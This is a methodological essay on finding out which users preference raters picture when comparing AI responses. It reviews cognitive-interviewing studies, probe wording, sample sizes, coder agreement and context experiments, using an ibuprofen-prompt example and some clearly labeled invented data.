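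None of these studies establishes that picturing a certain person changed the answer. The attitude behind an answer may instead shape whom people picture, as *How Do People Perceive Immigrants?* (Sidler, Knotz and Ruedin, 2024) suggests. The researchers showed 2,778 people in the United States, South Africa and Switzerland lists of groups and asked which ones they normally think about when they think about immigrants. In all three countries, people tended to associate immigrants with asylum seekers. The researchers conclude that existing attitudes largely shape people's image of immigrants, so someone who dislikes immigration tends to picture immigrants with unappealing traits. Similarly, a rater who finds clarifying questions irritating might choose response A for that reason and then, if asked, describe a healthy adult because A suits that user. Separating the two explanations requires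 an experiment in which the researcher specifies who the user is.

### When the interviewer names the answer

A researcher who suspects that some raters pictured a pregnant woman may want to ask them, "Did you think the user might be pregnant?" This is a directive probe, which names one interpretation and asks the person to confirm or deny it. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people answer such probes accurately.

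They ran the experiment during a real pretest of a questionnaire on Latino health in Chicago. They randomly assigned respondents to interviews with either directive or open probes, and analyzed 41 directive interviews and 26 open ones. Each man answered 30 survey questions and each woman 33, with a probe after every question.

For each question, Conrad and colleagues devised an interpretation that few people would arrive at on their own. One question was about how important it is to judge people by their own actions and not by those of their relatives. They expected respondents to imagine family members or acquaintances doing the judging, so the directive probe was "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" The open probe was "who were you picturing doing the judging?" If a respondent had trouble with the open probe, the interviewer could read a list of options that included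 strangers.

Two people then independently classified each reply and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.83). The table shows the percentage of a respondent's replies that fell into each category, averaged across respondents.

| Reply | Directive probes | Open probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave the unlikely interpretation and another one | 6.6% | 13.2% |
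| Gave a different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| Said no without giving another interpretation | 41.6% | not possible |
| Unclear | none | 3.1% |

Respondents were four times as likely to say yes to the unlikely interpretation as to volunteer it as their only one. Open probes produced more than five times as many different interpretations. (The paper's abstract has these two ratios the wrong way around.)

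The fourfold ratio probably overstates the problem. Someone who had thought of both strangers and relatives might just say yes to a directive probe, but would mention both in reply to an open one. The share of people who gave the unlikely interpretation, alone or with another, was 45.2% with directive probes, about double the 22.8% with open ones. If the open-probe rate is accurate, about half of the yes answers to the directive probes were false.

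The fivefold ratio arises at least partly because interviewers using a directive probe don't ask for any other interpretation, so respondents who said no had answered fully. This is another reason to avoid such probes. After two fifths of them, the interviewer knew that the respondent had not thought of strangers, but not whom they had thought of.

The extra yes answers came mainly from people without a bachelor's degree. They gave the unlikely interpretation in 53% of replies to directive probes and 21% of replies to open ones. Among graduates, the figures were 31% and 26%. Conrad and colleagues interpret this as people saying yes to save effort. They had also expected Latino respondents to say yes more often, out of politeness, but found no such pattern, and Cuban Americans said yes less often than non-Latino white respondents. This comparison is weak because only ten of the 67 respondents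 were non-Latino white.

Respondents aged 35 to 54 gave the unlikely interpretation somewhat less often than those under 35. This could matter for young rater teams, like the one that labeled data for InstructGPT. Physicians might be less easily led than raters without degrees, but 67 interviews are too few to rely on for that conclusion.

One objection is that people recognize an interpretation more easily than they recall one. Respondents in the open group may have thought of strangers without mentioning them, in which case fewer of the yes answers were false. Conrad and colleagues consider this unlikely because the probe came so soon after the question that people had little time to forget. Raters have more time to forget because they read two long responses between the prompt and the choice, so open probes about users may miss more than they did in Chicago.

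The experiment may also understate the risk for raters. It used deliberately implausible interpretations, and Conrad and colleagues suspect that people would say yes even more often to plausible ones. A pregnant user is plausible, and a rater who has just read response B has seen pregnancy mentioned.

Conrad and colleagues still accept a directive question when the interviewer only wants to confirm something the respondent has already said or implied. If a rater says "she shouldn't risk it", the interviewer may ask whether the rater was thinking of a woman. Asking whether the woman was pregnant would go beyond what the rater said.

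### Six probes for the ibuprofen comparison

The probes below apply these findings to a rater who has just chosen between responses A and B. Nobody has yet tested them on preference labels. The interviewer covers the text, then reads the probes in this order.

| Probe | Purpose | Bad version | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: "What was going through your mind while you were choosing?" | To see whether the user comes up before the interviewer mentions one | "Why did you choose A?" | It asks for a cause and invites the rater to defend A |
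| User: "What, if anything, came to mind about the person who wrote the prompt?" | To learn whom the rater pictured | "Did you think she might be pregnant?" | It names a user, and "yes" is the easiest reply |
| Context: "What, if anything, came to mind about the situation they were in?" | To learn what circumstances the rater assumed | "Could they have asked a pharmacist?" | It makes the rater consider something new |
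| Stakes: "What, if anything, did you think might happen to them after they read the response?" | To learn what the rater thought the user could gain or lose | "How dangerous would a wrong answer be?" | It assumes danger and asks for a fresh judgment |
| Anyone or no one: "Did you picture anyone in particular, or no one?" | To let a rater who pictured nobody say so | "Who exactly did you picture?" | It assumes that the rater pictured someone |
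| Different user: "Is there anyone for whom you would choose the other response, or would you choose the same one for everyone?" | To learn whether the rater thinks the choice depends on the user | "Would you still choose A for a pregnant woman?" | It suggests that A was a mistake |

The open probe comes first because it is the only one that doesn't mention a user. If the rater replies "I was thinking of my dad, he's not allowed it", the interviewer can be fairly sure that the wording didn't suggest him. The bad version, "Why did you choose A?", is useful for other purposes. Behr, Meitinger and colleagues (2017), in *Web probing*, use a similar probe to check whether the answer options make sense to respondents. They note that respondents usually reply with a short argument, so a rater who argues for A will probably talk about its dose and directness.

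The probes about user, context and stakes all contain "if anything", so that "nothing" is an acceptable reply. Published probes often omit such a phrase. An example from Behr and colleagues is "Which type of immigrants were you thinking of when you answered the question?", which assumes that the respondent thought of a type. Open probes avoid suggesting a particular answer, but they can still suggest that there should be one. The open probe from Chicago, "who were you picturing doing the judging?", assumes that the respondent pictured someone. Conrad and colleagues had no category for respondents who had pictured nobody, so some of the 74.1% may have made up a judge on the spot.

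A single question about the user would be shorter, but the replies would be hard to compare. Behr and colleagues found that the word "immigrant" made some respondents think of countries and others of religion, race or reasons for moving. If one rater says "a mum" and another says "someone who can't sleep", they may have imagined the same woman. Asking both raters about the user and the situation makes it easier to tell whether they did. But each extra probe is about something the rater may never have considered, so replies about context and stakes need more caution than replies to the open probe.

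The wording should also be as vague about the user as the prompt is. The interviewer says "the person" and "they", because "she" would rule out half of the possible users. In the stakes probe, the interviewer asks what "might happen", which covers good outcomes such as a cured headache as well as bad ones such as kidney damage. For some prompts, the person at risk is not the user. The user who asks about shrimp and a shellfish allergy may be cooking for a guest, so the interviewer would also ask what came to mind about anyone else the response could affect.

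The question of whether the rater pictured anyone comes after three probes about the user and their circumstances, because asking it earlier could prompt raters to start picturing people. Asking it at this point also lets raters correct the impression they have left, so a rater who said "an adult, I suppose" can now say "no one, really". However, some may feel bound by their earlier description and stick to it. A researcher could check for this by asking the question straight after the open probe for half of the raters and comparing how many in each half say "no one".

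Raters can also interpret "anyone in particular" in two ways. A rater who imagined a generic healthy adult might say yes, because they pictured a healthy person, or no, because they didn't picture a real person. The interviewer should follow either reply with "Can you say more about that?" and note whether the rater had in mind a real person, a kind of person or nobody.

Before the last probe, the interviewer uncovers the text so the rater can reconsider the choice. The bad version would mostly test medical knowledge, because almost any rater who has read response B will say that a pregnant woman needs more care, whether or not they thought of one earlier. The better version lets the rater name the user, though the reply is only a prediction of what they would choose. If a rater who chose A says "maybe someone with a bad stomach", they believe the choice depends on the user and have a specific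 risk in mind. If the rater says they would choose A for everyone, the reason may be taste or a settled view about how chatbots should answer.

### Running the interview

The interviewer should read the six probes exactly as written, so that different raters answer the same questions. Follow-up questions can be improvised, as long as they add nothing to what the rater has said. For example, the interviewer can safely ask "You mentioned your dad. What about him?" but can ask "So you were worried about kidney failure?" only if the rater has already mentioned kidneys. Conrad and colleagues point out that their results do not favor scripted probes over improvised ones, because an interviewer can lead the respondent with either.

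Paid raters may need more reassurance than survey respondents. A rater whose employer checks their labels may take any question about a label as a complaint and give whatever answer makes the label look careful. Behr and colleagues began their surveys by telling respondents that there were no right or wrong answers. An interviewer can tell raters the same, and add that nobody who manages their work will see the replies, if that is true. Behr and colleagues also told respondents in advance that some questions would ask what they had in mind. The interviewer should wait until after the first comparison to mention this, so that raters don't expect the first probe.

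Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in guidelines on cognitive interviewing for surveys in several countries, recommend that interviews last about an hour and never more than 90 minutes. If a rater needs eight minutes to read a comparison, choose a response and answer all six probes, an hour is enough for seven comparisons. They also suggest at least two rounds of interviews, so that the team can revise its questions after the first. With raters, the team could use the first round to check whether any probe confuses people or produces the same stock reply from everyone.

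Open probes will miss some users whom raters pictured but did not recall. To find these, the interviewer can read out a list of possible users and ask whether the rater had any of them in mind while choosing, or none. Sidler and colleagues included a "none of these" option in their lists. The list should come at the end of the session because the rater can't forget it afterwards. Some raters will say they pictured a user only because they heard that user listed. The researcher can estimate how many by adding a user whom hardly anyone would think of, such as a professional athlete worried about a drug test. If 20% of raters say they had the athlete in mind and 22% say the same of a pregnant woman, there is almost no evidence that raters pictured her. If the figures are 2% and 22%, the list has probably revealed some users that the open probes missed. Nobody appears to have tried this method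 with raters.

### Pictured before the choice or supplied on request

To find out whether a rater pictured a user before choosing, the interviewer should ask "When did that come to mind?" after each description. "And you were thinking of that when you chose?" would be another directive probe, and most raters would find it easy to agree. Raters may also misremember the timing, so the notes should record which probe prompted the description and whether the text was still covered.

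The invented remarks below show how an interviewer might record different replies.

| What the rater says | When it comes up | Record as |
|---|---|---|
| "I was thinking of my dad, he's not allowed it" | In reply to the open probe | Pictured before the choice |
| "Someone who's not sure it's safe. I got that from the 'can I'" | In reply to the user probe; the rater says it came to mind while reading the prompt | Probably pictured before the choice |
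| "An adult, I suppose. Just now, really" | In reply to the user probe | Supplied on request |
| "Oh, they could have kidney disease" | After the interviewer uncovers response B | Supplied on request |
| "No one. A just answered the question" | In reply to "anyone in particular, or no one?" | Nobody pictured |
| "Maybe someone pregnant. I don't know when I thought of that" | In reply to the stakes probe | Unclear |

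The mention of the father is the strongest evidence in the table, because the rater brought him up before the interviewer had referred to any user. The user who is "not sure it's safe" is weaker evidence, since the interviewer had already asked about the person. But the rater can point to the words in the prompt that suggested the idea, and Ericsson and Simon would treat such detail as a sign of genuine memory. The rater who cannot say when pregnancy came to mind may have thought of it before choosing or may be repeating response B. The interviewer should leave that reply as unclear, because a rater pressed to decide is likely to pick whichever answer seems more sensible.

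One rater's answers can also belong in several rows. A rater may picture their father before choosing, then add during the stakes probe that he might be alone at home. The father counts as pictured before the choice, but the detail about being alone counts as supplied unless the rater says it came to mind earlier. Recording the user, context and stakes separately keeps a vivid detail added late from seeming as reliable as the rater's account of whom they pictured.

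Descriptions of users that raters give only when asked are poor evidence of whom they pictured, but the researcher should still keep them. They show which users raters consider realistic, and the researcher will need them for a later experiment in which raters are told who is asking.

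## Sampling raters, coding their answers and measuring overlap

If one rater says "maybe someone pregnant", raters can evidently read the ibuprofen prompt that way. One remark doesn't show how common that reading is, or whether raters who read it that way choose differently. To find out, a researcher needs replies from enough of the right raters, a consistent way to sort the replies, and a calculation that compares them with the labels.

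### Whom to interview

The researcher should interview people who currently label for the developer. Colleagues and students are easier to recruit, but they haven't had the same training and feedback or worked through the same prompts, and any of these could affect whom a rater pictures.

Where people live can also affect what they imagine. Meitinger and Behr (2016), in *Comparing Cognitive Interviewing and Online Probing*, asked Germans how proud they were of their country's fair and equal treatment of all groups in society, then which groups they had thought of. Of 20 people interviewed around Mannheim, 70% had thought of ethnic minorities, compared with 28% of 95 people who answered online from across Germany. In Mannheim, 39% of residents had a migration background, and one interviewee explained that, as a resident, they immediately thought of the city's Bulgarians. A developer with raters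 in several countries could get similarly skewed results by interviewing only those near its head office.

From the pool, the researcher should pick raters who differ in ways that could plausibly change the user they imagine. For the ibuprofen prompt, the sample should include raters with and without medical training, and some who have been pregnant or have looked after a sick relative. For a request to soften an email to a manager, it should include people who have managed others. The sample should also include new and experienced raters, and some from each contractor.

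A sample chosen this way is good for finding scenarios but can't show how common they are. If a third of the interviewees pictured a patient, that may be because the researcher deliberately recruited nurses.

### How many interviews

Suppose a share *p* of raters picture a certain user. If the researcher interviews *n* raters at random and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one of them pictured that user is

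$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of raters who picture the user | 15 interviews | 30 interviews | 60 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.96 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.96 | >0.99 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

An image that no sampled rater reports may still occur among other raters. If none of 30 raters pictured a pregnant woman, the 95% upper limit on the share of all raters who do is 9.5%.

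A rater may also picture someone without the interview bringing it out. In *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, Blair and Conrad (2011) allow for this with a detection rate *d*, the chance that an interview reveals a problem when it occurs:

$$1-(1-dp)^n$$

If the probes reveal only half of the imagined users, the correct row of the table for each user is the one for half that user's share. Thirty interviews would then have a 79% chance of revealing a user whom 10% of raters picture. Blair and Conrad calculate that a 95% chance of finding a problem that occurs in 5% of interviews requires 65 interviews when *d*, the chance of detecting the problem in an interview where it occurs, is 0.9, and 148 when *d* is 0.4.

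Blair and Conrad also tested how many problems interviews reveal in practice. They took 60 questions from established surveys and deliberately damaged the wording of each. Ten interviewers then conducted 90 cognitive interviews, which revealed 210 different problems. Blair and Conrad repeatedly drew random samples of these interviews to see how many problems a smaller study would have found. Samples of five interviews revealed 47 problems on average, and samples of 15 revealed 94. Finding half of the problems took 20 interviews, and finding 80% took 50. The most serious problems tended to come up sooner, but with 25 interviews about a fifth of them were still more likely to be missed than found.

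These percentages may be too high, because the 210 problems exclude any that all 90 interviews missed. But some of the rarest problems may have been false alarms, which would make small samples look worse than they are.

Gordon Willis, a leading writer on cognitive interviewing, has argued that small samples are acceptable because the method doesn't aim to estimate percentages and one revealing interview can be enough. Blair and Conrad reply that nobody knows in advance whether that interview will be the fifth or the fiftieth. Missing a rare scenario has a limited effect on preference labels. If 5% of raters picture a certain user, they can change response A's share of the labels by at most five percentage points. A scenario that could reverse a 60/40 majority has to be more common than that, and 30 interviews will probably reveal it.

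Thirty interviews also fit survey practice. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong cite general advice to conduct 5 to 15 per round, and suggest no more than three a day because interviewers tire. Two rounds of 15 would take one interviewer at least ten days. Blair and Conrad suggest using the first round to decide whom to recruit for the second. If two nurses describe patients nobody else mentions, the second round could include more nurses. Recruiting this way makes the formula only a rough guide, because the raters are no longer a random sample. Raters trained by the same supervisor may also give similar answers, so 30 of them could reveal less than 30 independent raters would.

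In a small pool, the researcher can interview nearly everyone. For example, a team of 40 labeled data for InstructGPT. If four raters on a team that size picture a certain user, 30 interviews with randomly chosen raters have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of those four.

Each interview provides only one answer to an unexpected probe, so 30 interviews provide 30 answers. If the interviews cover seven comparisons, each comparison gets four or five. Counting how many raters picture each user requires many more answers.

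### Counting by web probing

If 40% of 20 randomly chosen raters pictured a patient, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. With 400 raters, it is about five. Researchers can reach that many people through web probing, which puts written, open-ended probes in an online questionnaire. For raters, the labeling tool could save the label after one comparison, hide the text and show the probe about the user.

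Meitinger and Behr compared web probing with face-to-face interviews by putting the same questions about national pride to 20 interviewees and 532 people online. Between 105 and 110 people answered each online probe. Depending on the probe, between 10.5% and 31.4% of the online group gave no usable reply, while almost all interviewees gave one. Usable replies averaged 12 words online and 47 in the interviews.

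The short online replies still contained nearly as much of what the researchers wanted as the interviews did. When asked what they had been thinking of, online respondents named 1.5 to 1.8 things each on average, and interviewees named 1.6 to 1.9. For the question about fair treatment, 10% of online respondents had thought of women and 12% of age discrimination, but no interviewee mentioned either. If 10% of people think of a particular group, 20 interviews would miss it by chance about one time in eight.

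Lenzner and Neuert (2017), in *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing*, repeated the comparison on four other questions, with 508 people online and 20 in face-to-face interviews. For each question, both methods led them to the same revision, even though 14% of online replies were unusable on average. The results differed more on how common each problem was. The term "civil disobedience" was unfamiliar to 30% of interviewees but only 5% of online respondents, perhaps because interviewees could comment on a question before hearing the probe.

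One of their questions poses a problem like that of the imagined user. Respondents rated how important it is that long-term residents who aren't citizens can vote in national elections, and were probed about which elections they had thought of. Just over half of each group had thought of all sorts of elections (55% in interviews and 53% online). People who had thought mainly of local elections rated the right to vote as more important. So web probing can show that people's answers are related to what they have in mind. But both studies tested attitude questions in Germany, and with only 20 interviews each, their comparisons of percentages are imprecise.

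Unusable replies are a bigger problem if the raters who leave the box empty are those who pictured nobody. Suppose 533 raters receive a probe, 400 give a usable reply and 160 of those describe a patient. That is 40% of the usable replies, but only 30% of all raters if the other 133 pictured nobody. The researcher should report both figures.

Replies of "no one" are also hard to interpret online. When Meitinger and Behr asked which achievements in the arts and literature people had thought of, 14% of the online group said none in particular, but no interviewee did. They suspect that some online respondents were saving effort, but acknowledge that the reply could be true. Interviewees may have named an author because someone was waiting for an answer. To find out whether raters who write "no one" mean it, a researcher could interview some of them soon afterward.

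### Recorded speech and AI interviewers

Raters can also speak their answers without an interviewer. Mockovak (2020), in *What Is Gained by Asking Retrospective Probes*, tested survey questions for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics with 25 people who had supervised workers. Participants worked alone at their computers, thinking aloud while software recorded their voices and screens. They then spoke their answers to written probes about nine of the questions. Thinking aloud revealed 32 problems with those nine questions, and the probes revealed nine more problems, all with two of the questions.

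Two participants skipped probes because they ran out of time, and the others skipped a probe only if they had already covered the issue. The participants worked for a company that tests websites, so they were used to thinking aloud and to having their performance rated. Paid raters are also used to having their work checked, so they may answer more conscientiously than an online survey panel, but most have no practice in thinking aloud. The study had no face-to-face group for comparison, but the same questions caused trouble in a field test with 427 employers.

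A written probe can't follow up on a vague reply, a weakness Behr and Neuert (2023) list in their slides on web probing. If a rater types "someone with a cold", an AI chatbot could ask "When did that come to mind?" *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) describes earlier research in which respondents rated chatbot interviews as comparable in quality to interviews conducted by people. But it notes that survey researchers have no systematic understanding of how well chatbots work for different types of question.

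The wording of a chatbot's follow-up questions also needs testing. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), each participant talked about stress from technology with a chatbot that used one of four kinds of probe throughout the interview. The same design could show whether some kinds of probe lead more raters to describe a user.

The main risk is that the chatbot will suggest an answer by asking a natural-sounding but directive probe, such as "Do you mean someone with a health condition?" The developer should restrict the chatbot to a fixed list of neutral follow-ups and read a sample of the conversations. No published study appears to have tried an AI interviewer on preference raters.

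### Turning replies into codes

To compare raters, the researcher has to sort their replies into categories, a step social scientists call coding. Like the interviewer's notes, the scheme below for the ibuprofen comparison keeps the user, the context and the stakes separate.

| What the coder records | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| User | healthy adult; patient at risk; adult whose health the rater didn't mention; no one in particular; unclear |
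| Context | can ask a pharmacist or doctor; has no one to ask; already taking another medicine; none; unclear |
| Stakes | delay or annoyance; minor side effect; serious harm; none; unclear |
| Timing, for each of the three | pictured before the choice; supplied on request; unclear |

The code for an adult of unstated health prevents the common mistake of recording "Someone normal, I suppose" as a healthy adult, when the rater may not have thought about health at all. Coders should also keep "no one in particular" separate from an empty box or "don't know", which may mean only that the rater didn't want to answer.

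The researcher can draft the codes from the first round of interviews but should finalize them before comparing any replies with labels. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to keep adjusting the codes until they match the labels.

Two people should then code every reply independently, without knowing which response the rater chose. A coder who knows that the rater chose A may assume that "someone normal" was healthy, and so create the pattern the study is looking for. Raters often reveal their choice as they talk ("A just answered the question"), so someone else should first delete such remarks. The researcher can check whether this worked by asking the coders to guess each rater's choice. If they guess better than they could from the description of the user alone, the replies still contain clues.

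### How often coders disagree

The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of replies they code the same way and $P_e$ is the share they would code the same way by chance. Suppose two coders each put 60% of replies under "healthy adult" and 40% under "patient at risk". By chance they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of replies. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.38/0.48, or 0.79.

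Analysts of cognitive interviews have often agreed much less. Conrad and Blair compared two interviewing styles in a study where eight interviewers conducted 40 interviews and four coders listened to all of them. The average kappa between an interviewer and a coder was only 0.31 for whether a person had a problem with a question. When they agreed that there was a problem, kappa for its type was 0.43. The number of problems per question fell from 0.42 for those found by at least one coder to 0.09 for those found by at least two and 0.004 for those found by all four.

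Conrad and Blair (2009), in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, again found surprisingly low agreement. When interviewers probed beyond what a person had said, they tended to see problems that most judges did not. But across all the interviews, the judges agreed fairly well on which questions most needed repair. Similarly, coders may disagree about individual raters but still agree on which comparisons lead raters to picture different users.

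Coding whom a rater pictured should be easier than deciding whether a question caused a problem, because raters often say outright whom they pictured. Meitinger and Behr's coders gave the same code 91% to 100% of the time, though that figure isn't corrected for chance. In the Chicago experiment on directive probes, coders classifying people's interpretations reached a kappa of 0.83. Deciding whether a rater pictured someone before or after choosing requires more guesswork, so kappa may be much lower for timing than for the pictured user. The researcher should report kappa separately for each row of the scheme, because an average would hide this difference.

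Researchers disagree about whether to measure agreement between analysts. Kristen Miller treats a cognitive interview as a story that shows how a person's life shapes their understanding of a question, and she proposes judging the analysis by standards such as credibility. In *Reaction to Kristen Miller's Cognitive Interviewing*, Conrad objects that without checking agreement, researchers can't know whether a result merely reflects one analyst's idiosyncrasies. Miller's approach may be better for understanding why a rater thinks of her father, but Conrad's objection is hard to avoid when a researcher counts scenarios, because the counts depend on who did the coding.

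### Using AI to code replies

Two people can easily code 40 interviews, but thousands of web replies would take them weeks. The best AI models can now match human coders on some tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave models the detailed instructions that human coders had used in an earlier study. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who had an alpha of 0.45 with one another. Weaker models did not consistently do as well. The human coders often disagreed, so matching them is a low standard.

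Models can also devise the categories themselves. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), GPT-5 and human coders each sorted survey answers into groups they had devised. Their groupings had a similarity of 0.61 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. The study also reports 0.68 for humans, but this compares human coders' detailed codes with their own broader themes. Without a figure for agreement between two people, it is unclear whether GPT-5 agreed with the human coders as well as another person would.

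Researchers can check a model's codes by comparing them with those of other models. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models independently coded 756 student answers and gave identical codes to 445 (58.9%), which the researchers accepted without further review. They caution that agreement between models shows only that the coding is reliable, and that it may still differ from human judgment. For example, three models could all wrongly code a rater's answer of "someone normal" as a healthy adult.

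Replies with little content are a particular risk when a language model does the coding. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on German survey answers. It found that they had trouble with replies that don't answer the question, and warns that their results could therefore look very different from those of human coders. Newer models may do better, but with preference labels, such a mistake could mean that raters who pictured nobody are recorded as having pictured a healthy adult. Before relying on a model, the researcher should have two people code a few hundred replies and compare the model with them on each code, starting with "no one in particular".

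### Forty raters and one comparison

In an invented study, 40 raters each answered an unexpected probe after the ibuprofen comparison and described a user they had pictured before choosing. The researcher set aside other raters who had pictured nobody. Two coders then classified the 40 users without knowing the raters' labels.

| User pictured | Chose A | Chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 21 | 3 | 24 |
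| Patient at risk | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 40 |

Overlap is the probability that two raters chosen at random pictured the same scenario. Forty raters form 40 × 39/2 = 780 pairs. The 24 who pictured a healthy adult form 276 pairs, and the 16 who pictured a patient form 120. So 396 of the 780 pairs share a scenario, which gives an overlap of 0.51.

The researcher then counts how many pairs of raters chose the same response. For example, the 21 raters who pictured a healthy adult and chose A form 210 such pairs, and the three who chose B form three more.

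| Pairs of raters | Number of pairs | Same label | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pictured a healthy adult | 276 | 213 | 77% |
| Both pictured a patient | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Same scenario (the two rows above) | 396 | 285 | 72% |
| Different scenarios | 384 | 120 | 31% |
| All pairs | 780 | 405 | 52% |

Pairs of raters who pictured the same kind of user agreed 41 percentage points more often than pairs who did not. Most of the disagreement was between the two groups, although the overall agreement rate of 52% makes the labels look almost random. Raters who pictured a patient still disagreed with one another 40% of the time, so something other than this difference in scenarios also affected their choices.

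The overlap depends on how finely the coders divide the users. If they split the 16 patients into eight pregnant women and eight people with kidney disease, the overlap falls from 0.51 to 0.43, even though the raters' answers haven't changed. This makes it hard to compare overlap between two comparisons unless their codes are equally detailed.

### Testing the gap by shuffling

A gap could also arise by chance. An ordinary significance test on the 780 pairs would exaggerate the evidence, because each rater belongs to 39 of them. A permutation test avoids this by shuffling raters instead of pairs:

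1. Keep each rater's label as it is.
2. Shuffle the 24 "healthy adult" and 16 "patient" codes and deal them out to the raters at random.
3. Recalculate the agreement rates and the gap between them.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the gap is at least 41 points.

If the imagined user has nothing to do with the label, the real gap should look like one of the shuffled ones. The shuffled gap averages zero and reaches 10 points only about 6% of the time. Of the roughly 62.9 billion ways to assign the codes, about 6 million produce a gap of 41 points or more, which is a probability of about 0.0001, or one shuffle in 10,500. A researcher who tests many comparisons should require stronger evidence from each, since about one in 20 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

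The test can't detect biased coding because it takes the codes as given. Suppose four of the raters in the healthy group who chose A had said only "someone normal" but had pictured a patient. Moving them to the other group shrinks the gap from 41 points to 18. If the coders had known the labels, they could have created more than half of the gap by the way they coded those four answers.

### Why the gap does not prove cause

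Even with perfect coding, the imagined user may not have caused the choice. Raters may have chosen a response first and then described a user who suited it. Counting only the users raters say they pictured before choosing makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A third factor may also affect both what raters picture and which response they prefer. If all 16 raters who pictured a patient were nurses, and training led three quarters of nurses to prefer the cautious response whomever they pictured, the counts would be the same as in the table. How carefully raters read could have a similar effect, because someone who skims response B may miss the word "pregnant" and also underrate B.

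The researcher can check for causes like these if they were recorded. For example, to allow for medical training, the researcher can run the permutation test by shuffling codes separately among nurses and among other raters. This works only if some nurses pictured a healthy adult and some other raters pictured a patient. It also can't account for unrecorded causes, so the next step is an experiment in which the researcher tells raters who is asking.

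## Testing whether the imagined scenario caused the label

In the invented study of 40 raters, 21 of the 24 who pictured a healthy adult chose response A, compared with 4 of the 16 who pictured a patient. Raters may still have chosen first and then described a user who fit their choice. Asking them would not show whether they did, because Nisbett and Wilson found that people are poor at reporting what caused their choices.

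Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) explain in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* why comparing people who imagined different things cannot show whether what they imagined caused their answers. Such people also differ in worldview and personality, which may affect their answers directly. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person is told. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, differences between the groups' answers then reflect the difference in what they were told, plus random noise. A researcher could tell some raters that the ibuprofen user is healthy and others that the user is at risk, then compare their labels.

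No published study appears to have used such an experiment to check preference raters' reports of what they imagined. Several studies have shown that judgments of AI responses can change when the judge knows more about the user, although the judge was often an AI model.

### Comparing responses with and without context

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) started with 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test AI models. Three AI models all classified 1,881 of these prompts as needing more context. The researchers added this context as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question was whether the user had hypertension, and the answer was yes. Each prompt had about nine such questions, some about the user's age or expertise and others about the preferred length or format of the response.

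They then collected 2,700 human ratings, using 100 prompts for each of three pairs of AI models. Three people judged each comparison in each of three settings. In the first, neither the raters nor the models saw any context. In the second, only the raters saw the context, so the responses stayed the same. In the third, the models also saw the context and wrote new responses to fit it. The table shows how often each model won by majority vote, with ties making up the rest.

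| Models compared | No context | Only raters see context | Raters and models see context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% and 49% | 41% and 51% | 53% and 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59% and 38% | 46% and 36% | 56% and 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% and 54% | 37% and 50% | 49% and 34% |

The human ranking reversed for two of the three pairs, but only when the models had rewritten their responses. Those reversals mainly show that some models were better at using the context. When raters judged the original responses with context, the leading model in each pair stayed ahead. Claude's win rate changed the most, falling 13 points as ties became more common. Each percentage comes from at most 100 prompts, so a change of that size could be due to chance.

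Context also made raters agree somewhat more often. Malaviya and colleagues measure agreement as the percentage of judgments that match the majority label for each comparison, averaged over all comparisons. If two of three raters choose the same option, agreement is about 67%, even though only one of the three pairs of raters agrees. Without context, agreement was between 66% and 71%. This is low, because three people choosing at random among two responses and a tie would score 63%.

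Agreement rose by 3 to 5 points when only the raters saw the context and by 3 to 9 points when the models saw it too. Only the 9-point rise, for Claude and Llama, was statistically significant. No increase was significant when only the raters saw the context and the responses stayed the same, which is the setting closest to telling a rater who the person asking about ibuprofen is.

Even a significant increase in agreement would be hard to attribute to the user. Raters who saw the context first had to check whether each response satisfied every answer in the list, and they may have agreed more because they shared that checklist. This could also explain why they justified fewer of their choices by style, length or tone. Since each prompt came with only one set of answers, the study could not show whether raters would choose differently for two different users.

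The five AI judges in the study reacted more strongly to context than the human raters did. With the original responses, seeing the context reversed the judges' ranking of all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had been nearly tied. A researcher who used AI judges instead of human raters could therefore greatly overestimate how much context matters to people.

### Safety ratings for a particular user

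Evidence that the user matters looks stronger in safety studies, but much of it comes from AI judges. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from three AI models. They recruited professionals in healthcare and financial advice to write profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each piece of advice from 1 to 7, with and without a profile.

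Without a profile, o3 rated the advice about 5 on average, or safe on the scale. With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, its average rating for the same advice fell to about 3, or somewhat unsafe. One prompt asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The response suggested eating less and weighing oneself once or twice a week, which is reasonable for most adults. The profile described a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia, and such tracking could trigger a relapse for her.

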